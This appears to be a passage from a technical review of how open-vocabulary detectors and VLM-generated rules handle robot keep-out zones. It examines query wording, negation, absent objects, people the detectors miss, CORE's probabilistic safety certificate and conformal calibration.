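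The words that hurt performance differ between detectors. "Hiker" cut GLIP's AP by more than half but barely affected unadapted Grounding DINO, while "body" cut OmDet-Turbo's AP by a similar amount. GLIP's drop is more likely a quirk of the model than a sign that "hiker" poorly describes someone lying in the leaves, since the other three unadapted detectors scored nearly as well with "hiker" as with "person".

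OWLv2's design keeps the other names in a query from affecting its results, but changing the name itself can still affect them. Before adaptation, its results for these six names were within 3.5 points of each other. After adaptation, they ranged from 40.0 to 59.0.

Adaptation widened some of these gaps. Grounding DINO's AP rose from 57.8 to 64.3 for "person", the word in its training queries, but fell from 53.7 to 39.3 for "missing person". A company that tunes a detector on data from its own warehouse with the word "person" could therefore make it worse at finding people when a worker uses the word "staff" or "visitor", and wouldn't notice if it tested only with "person".

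After the query wording changed, the detectors still put boxes around nearly as many people, but the boxes' scores separated people less well from everything else. Average recall, which measures how many people a detector finds regardless of how it ranks them, fell only from 70.2 to 59.9 when GLIP searched for "hiker", and from 78.1 to 76.5 when adapted Grounding DINO searched for "missing person".

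No threshold therefore works well for a robot. A high one leaves people off the map, and a low one puts a 1.5 m keep-out zone around stumps and bags. Searching for several synonyms and keeping all the boxes would protect against one bad word, but it would also keep the false alarms from every synonym.

### When a van isn't a car

When the query is "hiker", a detector might at least count the same figures as people that a speaker would, but other words name categories whose boundaries are unclear. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) encountered such categories in *DASH* while collecting web images in which a vision-language model wrongly reports an object. They used OWLv2 to confirm automatically that the object was absent, with a threshold of only 0.1 so that it would seldom miss an object that was present.

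For each of 380 objects, ten pictures were then checked by hand, all of them pictures in which a vision-language model had reported the object and OWLv2 had not. The object was present in 5.2% of them. Because the pictures were selected this way, that figure isn't OWLv2's general miss rate. The errors were concentrated in a few categories. For "car", OWLv2 didn't count trucks or vans. For "mouse" and "egg", it missed plush mice and coloured eggs. It also missed some clearly visible pots and taps.

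The pots and taps are ordinary missed detections, but the vans are a category mismatch. Many people would say a van isn't a car, but most of them would still expect "stay a metre away from the cars" to cover the van in the driveway. Augustin and colleagues already used a threshold well below the usual 0.25 to 0.5, so lowering it further might not help much and would add false boxes. As with the missed chair, the robot would probably lose only the extra margin.

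One remedy is to have a model turn the rule into a fuller list of object names. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) prompts a model with the picture, a safety regulation and one or two starting keywords to list the phrases a detector needs to find every instance of the regulated object. The model must use the regulation to decide which objects count, and leave out those mentioned only in the regulation's conditions.

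If the rule were "stay a metre away from the cars so you don't scratch them", such a model could add "van" and "truck" to the list and leave out a toy car on the lawn. But it can list only what it identifies in the picture. The longer list may also change what the detector finds, unless the robot uses OWLv2 or sends each phrase separately.

### "Any rug except the red one"

Some rules use words such as "not" or "without" to define what they cover. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that detectors tend to ignore these words. A standard model returned the same boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". One cause the paper identifies is that such words are rare in training captions, making up 0.04% of the words in one widely used set. The other is that detectors give these words little weight, partly because they process "not" and "lying" as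 separate pieces of text and respond mainly to "lying".

Ordinary AP can hide this failure. If a detector draws a box around the same dog for both "black dog" and "dog that is not black", one box is correct and earns credit. A stricter version of AP first removes overlapping boxes that the detector gave for contradictory descriptions. On a benchmark of such pairs, Grounding DINO scored 54.0 by ordinary AP and 36.8 by the stricter version.

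Kang and colleagues' fix has two parts. The first is a training set of 91,110 captions in which negation words are over 200 times as common as in the ordinary captions. GPT-4o looked at an outlined object, listed features it had and features it lacked, and wrote a true and a false caption, such as "a woman without a red hoodie" for a woman who isn't wearing one. The second part merges the negation and the word it modifies into one vector before the detector uses them:

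$$\bar{t} = \frac{\beta\, t_{\text{not}} + t_{\text{lying}}}{\beta + 1}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, "not" makes up two thirds of the result, so the detector can't respond to "lying" alone.

| Grounding DINO | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter AP, contradictory pairs | 36.8 | 47.6 |
| False positive rate, contradictory pairs | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| AP, descriptions of something absent | 22.5 | 29.7 |

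The training captions seem to account for most of the drop in false positives. In a test with a smaller version of the training set, adding the merging step raised the stricter AP from 41.8 to 44.5 but barely changed the false positive rate, which went from 48.6% to 48.5%. Even with the full fix, the rate is 44.1%, which is far too high for a rule that depends on the word "not".

If a user tells a robot to keep off any rug except the red one and the detector ignores "except", the red rug becomes forbidden too, and the robot takes a needless detour or gets stuck. Similarly, "keep 1.5 m from anyone not wearing a hard hat" becomes a rule about everyone. These mistakes are inconvenient, but they make the robot more cautious than the rule requires.

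With a permission, the same mistake is dangerous. "You may drive over rugs that aren't white" becomes permission to drive over all of them. A designer can avoid negation in the query by searching for "rug" and "red rug" separately and subtracting one region from the other:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{rug}} \setminus \mathcal{F}_{\text{red rug}}.$$

But subtraction can let the robot onto floor that was off limits, which the union of failure sets in the earlier systems could never do. Subtraction therefore avoids a blocked path but risks a violation. If the detector marks a brown rug as "red rug" under warm evening light, for example, the robot may drive over it.

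### Searching for something that isn't there

A household rule may name something that isn't in the room, such as "keep away from the cat" when the cat is outside. The correct result is then no region. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested how often search systems get this right, using stored pictures from eight scanned apartments and 100 queries per apartment. Of these queries, 30% were for objects that weren't there.

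The system first compares the query with stored pictures, or with captions that a model wrote for them, and picks the five pictures most likely to show the object. It then selects one of the five or reports that the object is absent. Specificity is the share of absent objects that the system reports as absent, and recall is the share of present objects that it correctly finds.

| How the system selects | Specificity | Recall |
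|---|---|---|
| Always take the best caption match | 0% | 66.7% |
| Language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 checks the five pictures | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Language model with captions and SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| SAM 3 checks every stored picture | 67.6% | 72.5% |

The first four rows use captions to pick the five pictures. The language model reported over 90% of the absent objects as present because it was free to guess from context. If a caption mentioned a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model might infer that there was dish soap too. Such guesses also helped it find objects that the captions left out.

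SAM 3's presence score comes from the picture itself. But when the object was absent, running SAM 3 on every picture was less reliable than running it on only five, because each extra picture is another chance for a false match. A robot that checks every camera frame for a cat all day has the same problem on a larger scale.

Paul and colleagues also ran the system on a small wheeled robot. With captions and SAM 3, it wrongly reported only one of 15 absent objects as present. The robot's task was to find objects, not avoid them, and the task affects which error matters more. A robot that fetches medicine may make a wasted trip if it detects a box that isn't there, so high specificity is worth some loss of recall. For a robot with a keep-out rule, missing an object is usually the worse error.

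By that standard, the table's best row for fetching is the worst SAM 3 row for avoiding. Its recall was 63.8%, so the system missed over a third of the objects that were present, either by reporting them absent or by choosing the wrong picture. A robot that applied a rule only after such a search would often leave the object unprotected. AEGIS works like the first row: it always keeps the best box, so it never reports that an obstacle is absent.

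Longer descriptions made the SAM 3 check less reliable. When it ran on every picture, SAM 3 found 92% of the objects named in queries like "microwave" but far fewer when the query added a colour or location, as in "backpack by the couch". With caption search and SAM 3, recall dropped by 17 points. Users add such details to single out one object, so the robot may fail more often to apply more exact rules.

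### People whom detectors miss

"Person" is among the easiest words for these detectors, but they find some people more easily than others. Most tests that compare people by posture or mobility aid use detectors with a fixed list of categories, which don't depend on wording. Text-queried detectors may miss similar groups of people if their training pictures have similar gaps.

Posture matters a great deal when the training pictures lack variety. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ForestPersons*, the dataset behind the forest-search pictures of people, labelled everyone as standing, sitting or lying. They trained ten detectors on standing people only and then on all three postures. The results for two of them are typical:

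| Detector and training | AP, standing | AP, sitting | AP, lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standing only | 58.0 | 47.0 | 42.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, all postures | 63.1 | 66.1 | 61.0 |
| YOLOv11, standing only | 60.1 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| YOLOv11, all postures | 65.5 | 65.7 | 65.1 |

Detectors trained on suitable pictures find people lying down almost as well as upright people, but most public datasets show people upright. Someone who has fallen may lie partly below a home robot's lidar scan. If the detector misses them too, the robot loses both the 1.5 m margin and some of its ordinary collision protection.

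A motionless person can be very hard to detect from far away. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed one person from a drone and checked whether that person was among a detector's 16 strongest detections. When the person lay in the open, sat by a tree or was half hidden under branches, all while still and in ordinary clothes, the detections included them in at most 7.5% of samples from 60 m or higher. With a bright vest, the figure reached 95% at 60 m and 100% at 90 m for the best setup, but the vest helped much less at 117 m. The clips came from one site, and distance, posture and cover varied together, so they don't show which one caused the misses. Most ground robots also see people from much closer.

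Indoors, furniture often hides part of a person's body, and a sofa or desk can hide the lower half. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars and found that hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and hiding lower-body joints raised it most. The detectors were also more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, as someone waiting usually does, or who were side-on to the camera.

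*PMMA* (2026) compared seven detectors on a dataset that separates users of canes, walkers and wheelchairs. Cane users were the hardest to detect, probably because canes are thin and the detectors mistook cane users for pedestrians without canes. The detectors did better on wheelchair users but often confused them with people using walkers.

These confusions are harmless under a rule to keep 1.5 m from people, as long as all the labels count as people. They matter if the user asks for more room around someone who can't step aside quickly. Under the rule "Keep 3 m from anyone with a cane", the robot would give many cane users only the usual 1.5 m or, if it has no general rule about people, no margin at all.

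The forest data can't be used to answer the question for children, because neither the pictures of people nor those of belongings are labeled with ages. When a small child is behind a sofa, only the head may be visible, which is less of the body than the pedestrian detectors had in view when a car hid an adult's legs.

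## CORE: a guarantee that allows for missed detections

Theorem 1 of AEGIS assumes correct perception, so it doesn't cover a robot whose detector misses a person lying on the floor or half hidden by a sofa. CORE, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, has a theorem that allows for such misses. It uses the probability that one look detects a hazard, and the number of looks the robot gets as it approaches, to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe area.

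In the system by Santos and colleagues, a person tells the robot what to avoid. CORE instead receives only general guidance, such as "follow pedestrian social norms", and a VLM writes the specific rules based on the camera images.

### Rules written from a camera image

The VLM, Gemma 3 27B, lists the things in view that matter for safety and pairs each with one of four spatial terms. ON is for surfaces, so ON(floor) usually marks where the robot may drive. NEAR is for solid objects the robot could hit. AROUND covers the surroundings of a hazard or a person, as in AROUND(wet_floor_sign), and BETWEEN covers the gaps in a row of objects such as traffic cones. The model also writes a short justification for its choices.

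SAM 3 takes each name as a query and returns a mask. For ON and NEAR, the software uses the mask as it is. For BETWEEN, it draws the smallest convex outline around all the masks with that name. For AROUND, it widens the mask with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. It then subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{safe}} = \Big(\bigcup_j \mathcal{I}^{\text{safe}}_j\Big) \setminus \Big(\bigcup_k \mathcal{I}^{\text{unsafe}}_k\Big).$$

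Floor that lies in both ON(floor) and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) is therefore unsafe.

The width in metres of a 25-pixel margin depends on the object's distance from the camera. The simulated camera has a focal length of 275 pixels, so the margin extends 0.64 m to each side of a sign 7 m away but only 0.27 m at 3 m. In one test task, the robot had to stay at least 1 m from a forklift, but AROUND has no setting for a distance in metres.

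### The vote in each cell

The software projects the labeled pixels onto a floor grid with 20 cm cells and counts the safe and unsafe points in each cell. The cell's score is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

and the cell counts as safe if the score is at least 0.5. The CBF filter then keeps the robot inside the safe cells.

Suppose CORE misses a wet-floor sign in 6 of 10 observations, and each observation adds the same number of points to a cell beside the sign. In those six observations, CORE treats the cell as ordinary floor, so ON(floor) makes its points safe. The cell's score is therefore 0.6, and the robot may drive there despite four correct detections.

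CORE therefore counts a missed detection as a vote that the floor is safe. The union that Santos and colleagues use would have closed the cell for the rest of the run after any one of the four detections. But it would also close a cell after one false alarm in ten sightings, whereas CORE would give that cell a score of 0.9 and leave it open. Raising CORE's threshold to 0.7 would close the cell beside the sign, but it would also close any cell with false alarms in four sightings out of ten.

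In practice, sightings don't carry equal weight. The number of pixels a patch of floor covers falls roughly as $1/Z^3$ with distance $Z$, because the patch looks both smaller and flatter from farther away. If the software uses every pixel, a look from 4 m adds about 3.4 times as many points as one from 6 m. A single look from 4 m can then outweigh three contrary looks from 6 m, whether it is a correct detection or a miss.

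### The theorem in four steps

Let $r$ be the distance from the robot to the nearest undetected hazard. The robot can't measure $r$, but the proof only has to show that $r$ rarely reaches zero.

1. A function $\underline{m}(r)$ gives a cautious estimate of the probability that one look detects a hazard at distance $r$.
2. If the looks are independent, the probability that $k$ looks all miss the hazard is $(1-\underline{m}(r))^k$. The more often the robot has looked, the less likely it is that an undetected hazard is close.
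3. The proof converts the distance into a danger score, $c/(r+\ell)$. With the published values, $c = 1$ and $\ell = 0.1$ m, the score is 0.24 at 4 m, 0.91 at 1 m and 10 when the robot enters the hazard. The robot must look often enough, or drive slowly enough, to keep the expected score at or below 1. A score that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 with a probability of at most 10%. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, extends this limit from one moment to the whole run, as long as the expected score doesn't grow.
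4. In some scenes, the detector may fail however often the robot looks. The proof reserves part of the permitted risk, $\gamma$, for these scenes and applies the first three steps to the others.

If $\delta$ is the total permitted risk, then

$$P(\text{robot ever enters an unsafe area}) \le (\delta - \gamma) + \gamma = \delta.$$

Ravichandran and colleagues set $\delta$ at 10%. In the main text, they reserve a third of it, about 3.3%, for the scenes in which detection always fails.

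### When every look fails

In tests on 100 images, Gemma 3 27B identified the unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. If three observations are independent, the chance that all of them miss a hazard is $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%. But a sign that is faded, backlit or edge-on to the camera looks much the same a few seconds later. If the model fails on the same 15% of scenes every time, more observations don't reduce the 15% miss rate.

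The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Each row of this table keeps the average detection rate at 85% and changes only the share of scenes in which every look fails:

| Scenes in which every look fails | Detection rate per look in the other scenes | Chance that three looks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 0.3% |
| 3.3% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 94.4% | 10.0% |
| 15% | 100% | 15.0% |

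A reserve of 3.3% is enough only if persistent failures make up at most 22% of all misses. The 100-image test can't show whether they do, because Ravichandran and colleagues report only average accuracy, not how often repeated looks at the same scene fail together.

Whether misses are independent would also affect which model to use. Gemma 3 12B got 67% of the unsafe regions right and took 2.2 seconds per answer, while the 27B version took 4.1 seconds. At CORE's top speed of 0.35 m/s, the robot needs 11.4 seconds to cover 4 m, which is enough for five looks with the small model and two with the large one. If the looks are independent, the small model misses a hazard on every look 0.4% of the time and the large one 2.3%. If the same scenes always fail, the figures are 33% and 15%.

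The same problem arises in aviation voting systems. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the vote fails about once in 20,000 signs, well within the target of one failure in 5,000 taxi operations. But if dirt or glare hid 1% of signs in all 12 images, the vote would fail at least once in 100 signs, 50 times the target rate.

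The two voting rules also treat ties differently. Pai's system confirms a sign that has six detections and six misses, but in CORE's map an even split leaves the floor open to the robot.

### What the 90% certificate covers

The appendix drops the reserve described in the main text by setting $\gamma$ to zero. This means assuming that the detection rate holds in every context, which Ravichandran and colleagues call "not conservative". To allow for sampling error in the 85% detection rate, they use a lower bound of 75%. They then assume three looks over 4 m and obtain a certificate that at least 90% of runs are safe. They note that the certificate would drop to 75% if the 25% of misses all came from contexts in which detection always fails.

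Three independent looks, each with a 75% chance of detection, all miss only 1.6% of the time. CORE's inequality would therefore still hold with 3.3% set aside as the reserve, but the paper gives no evidence that 3.3% is enough.

The robot may also get fewer than three looks. Ravichandran and colleagues assume about 3 seconds per VLM answer but measured an average of 4.37 seconds, which leaves time for only two complete looks over 4 m. Two independent looks both miss 6.3% of the time, so the certificate would still hold. Slowing the robot to 0.3 m/s would restore the third look.

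A building's layout can also reduce the number of looks the robot gets. The software discards readings closer than 3 m, where nearby objects block the camera's view, and those beyond 7 m, where depth estimates are poor. The 4 m in the calculation is presumably the length of this range. If a sign comes into view around a corner at 5 m, the robot has 2 m left to detect it, enough for one look at full speed.

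A larger gap lies between the theorem and the voting rule. The theorem treats a hazard as found after the first successful look, but the map closes a cell only when most of its points are unsafe. With three looks of equal weight, at least two have to succeed. At a detection rate of 75%, the chance that fewer than two succeed is

$$0.25^3 + 3 \times 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 15.6\%,$$

which exceeds the 10% limit even when all the looks are independent. With two looks, both have to succeed, and the chance of failure is 44%. If the last and closest look outweighs the others, it alone decides, and the chance is 25%. These figures follow from the map's formula. Ravichandran and colleagues don't discuss the difference, which they could remove by calculating the probability of winning the vote instead of the probability of one detection.

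The calibration also covers only the VLM. The 85% measures whether Gemma wrote the right rules for an image, not whether SAM 3 found the named object or whether the depth readings put it in the right place. The theorem would allow a detection rate that includes all three, but nobody measured one. If SAM 3 found a correctly named object 90% of the time, the combined rate would be 76.5% before counting any depth errors.

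### Results in simulation

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area, with five runs of each. In six tasks, the planner steered the robot toward a violation, such as cutting across grass or passing close to a person. The other six were safe, and the filter was supposed to let the robot proceed. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs.

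| Source of the rules | Violations prevented, of 30 | Safe tasks completed, of 30 | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules, given in advance | 29 | 30 | 98.3% |
| CORE | 28 | 29 | 95.0% |
| Language model, before seeing the scene | 5 | 28 | 55.0% |
| None, collisions only | 0 | 30 | 50.0% |

The language model in the third row had the same instructions as CORE's VLM but no images. It wrote generic rules, such as avoiding "hazard indicators", that worked only in obvious cases like prominent warning signs. It scored 55.0%, barely above the 50% that a robot gets for completing every safe task and preventing nothing. The comparison shows that seeing the scene helps, but not whether CORE does better than a person on site who can name the hazards.

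Both of CORE's violations came from missing rules. In one hospital run, a wet-floor sign was visible in the camera image, but the VLM's output listed only the floor, a trash can and a table, with a justification that there were no hazards. SAM 3 therefore never received the query "wet floor sign", so better segmentation could not have helped. ON(floor) also made the floor around the sign count as safe.

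The VLM named the sign in the other four runs of that task. In the failed runs, it did produce the right rules, but too late to keep the robot out. This is mild evidence against the worst case, in which a scene that fails once fails every time.

In CORE's other failure, depth noise created a false obstacle that blocked a safe task. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute no failures to enforcement, so the CBF filter worked whenever the map was right. That result depends partly on how they classify failures. They count a rule that arrives too late as a reasoning error, even though the filter can't keep a robot out of an area it has already entered.

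The CORE paper cites the 93% of violations prevented as support for the 90% certificate. But that figure comes from 28 successes in 30 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 99% for the true rate, and the runs cover only six tasks.

### Results on a Spot robot

CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%) on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It failed in two of the 15 safe runs and two of the 15 unsafe ones.

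The published breakdown attributes 3.9% of runs to wrong rules and 9.0% to grounding. Neither percentage matches a whole number of runs out of 30, since one run is 3.3% and three are 10.0%, and they add up to 12.9% instead of 13.3%. According to the written description, one run failed because the VLM wrote an overly strict rule that blocked a safe route, and all the other failures came from objects the system misplaced or failed to detect. There were therefore probably one failure from rules and three from grounding, again with none from enforcement.

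If so, both violations on the real robot were grounding errors, since the only bad rule made the robot too cautious. In simulation, both violations came from the VLM. The certificate relies on calibrating only the VLM, so it doesn't account for grounding errors. Four violations are too few to show which component fails more often.

### Calibrating on whole rooms

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin for the next case. To apply it to a detector, researchers collect $N$ cases in which they know the truth, calculate an error score for each, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$, the margin is the score at position

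$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

With 99 cases and a permitted rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th score. The error on a new case from the same population will fall within this margin at least 90% of the time, regardless of the detector or the cause of its errors.

Correlated misses matter much less when each case is a whole room instead of one image. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around chairs. Each room's score is the margin needed for the boxes to cover every chair from every sampled viewpoint. The score therefore depends only on the detector's worst underestimate in that room, whether it occurs in one frame or a hundred.

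With a target of keeping the robot safe in 85% of rooms, the method added 0.73 m to every side of every box. A version that averaged errors over viewpoints added only 0.02 m. With the larger margin, the robot stayed safe in 90% of 30 real room layouts, each with four to eight chairs. With the smaller margin, it mistook occupied space for free space in every layout and hit a chair in half of them.

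An extra 0.73 m on each side turns a chair 0.5 m wide into an obstacle almost 2 m wide. To recover some of this space, the robot keeps a spot closed only if every frame so far has marked it as occupied. It therefore takes the intersection of the frames, whereas Santos and colleagues take the union. The intersection is reasonable here because, in at least 85% of rooms, the enlarged boxes cover all the visible chairs in every frame. It would be unsafe with raw detections, because a single miss could reopen a spot where a chair stands.

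*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to labels. The robot has to keep different distances from different categories of object, for example 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars. Each environment's score is the worst labelling error across all map cells, sampled paths and times. Each cell then gets a set of possible labels, and the planner uses the label that requires the most caution, as in Wang and colleagues' system. If no route remains, the robot explores to narrow down the labels.

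George Pappas co-wrote both this paper and the one on CORE, but the two guarantees need different assumptions. Sundarsingh and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require looks to be independent, because their score already counts a mistake that persists for a whole run. It requires a fixed list of categories, calibration environments similar to the new one, and a sensor reading from every object in view. An object that returns no reading counts as free space. A wet-floor sign would get its own distance only if it were already on the list, whereas CORE's VLM can name one without a list.

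Both methods also become very cautious if the detector often fails completely. If the map assigned almost no probability to some cell's true label in more than 10% of the calibration environments, nearly every cell would have to keep nearly every label to meet a 90% guarantee, and the robot would have to stay as far from a tree as from a car.

Conformal prediction can also correct the size of an obstacle. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) fits an ellipsoid to the measured points of each obstacle, as AEGIS does, and enlarges it before passing it to a CBF. The enlarged ellipsoid contains all of the obstacle's true points with a set probability. This could cover the tips of a rod that the original fit cut off. It can't help with an obstacle the robot never detected, because there is no ellipsoid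 to enlarge. The probability also applies to each obstacle separately, so with five obstacles at 90% each, the chance of covering all five could be as low as 50%. Dong and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### When the names change after calibration

A calibration can also fail when the robot searches for new names. In *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026) studied segmenters that give each pixel a set of plausible labels. They set a threshold at which the sets should omit the true label for 10% of pixels on average. When they expanded the list of labels from 150 names to 845, the miss rate rose to 13.8–15.4% in two model families, CAT-Seg and FC-CLIP. When a language model added names for each image, much as CORE's VLM does, the rate reached about 21% in the three models tested.

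The increase is hard to notice from the output. In one CAT-Seg model, the miss rate rose to 15.2% while the average set grew only from 1.9 to 2.2 labels per pixel.

This happens because the requested names interfere with each other, as they also do in fusion-based detectors. Munim and colleagues remove the interference by scoring each name against a fixed reference list instead of the other requested names, which brings the miss rate back to 9.9%. SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time, so CORE shouldn't have this problem.

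Even with the fix, the 10% limit applies only to the original 150 names. One corrected CAT-Seg model missed 34% of the pixels for the average added name, partly because the added names were rarer and harder. So calibrating on chairs and tables wouldn't show how often a robot finds a wet-floor sign. The limit is also an average over images, so the segmenter could meet it and still miss the same object every time in a particular room.

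The label sets that Wang and colleagues use to choose clearances have a similar gap. Their robot starts with an empty list of hazards and adds names from the checker during the run. It gives an object extra clearance only if a known label is close enough to that object, so the first wet-floor sign it meets gets no extra clearance until the checker names it.

Their guarantee, which applies only after the robot has learned every relevant name, limits the long-run share of steps at which the robot is too close to something to

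$$\alpha + \tau\Delta + 2\epsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\tau\Delta$ allows for changes in the scene while the robot waits for the checker, and $\epsilon$ allows for dependence between successive steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $\epsilon$ could be large when neighbouring views are correlated, though they saw little effect in their tests.

A long-run average also permits clustered failures. A robot that spent equal time in ten rooms would meet a 90% target if it was safe at every step in nine of them and unsafe at every step in the tenth. In the 30 real trials, the label sets met their 90% target, but the robot came too close to an object in five trials and reached its goal in only 14.
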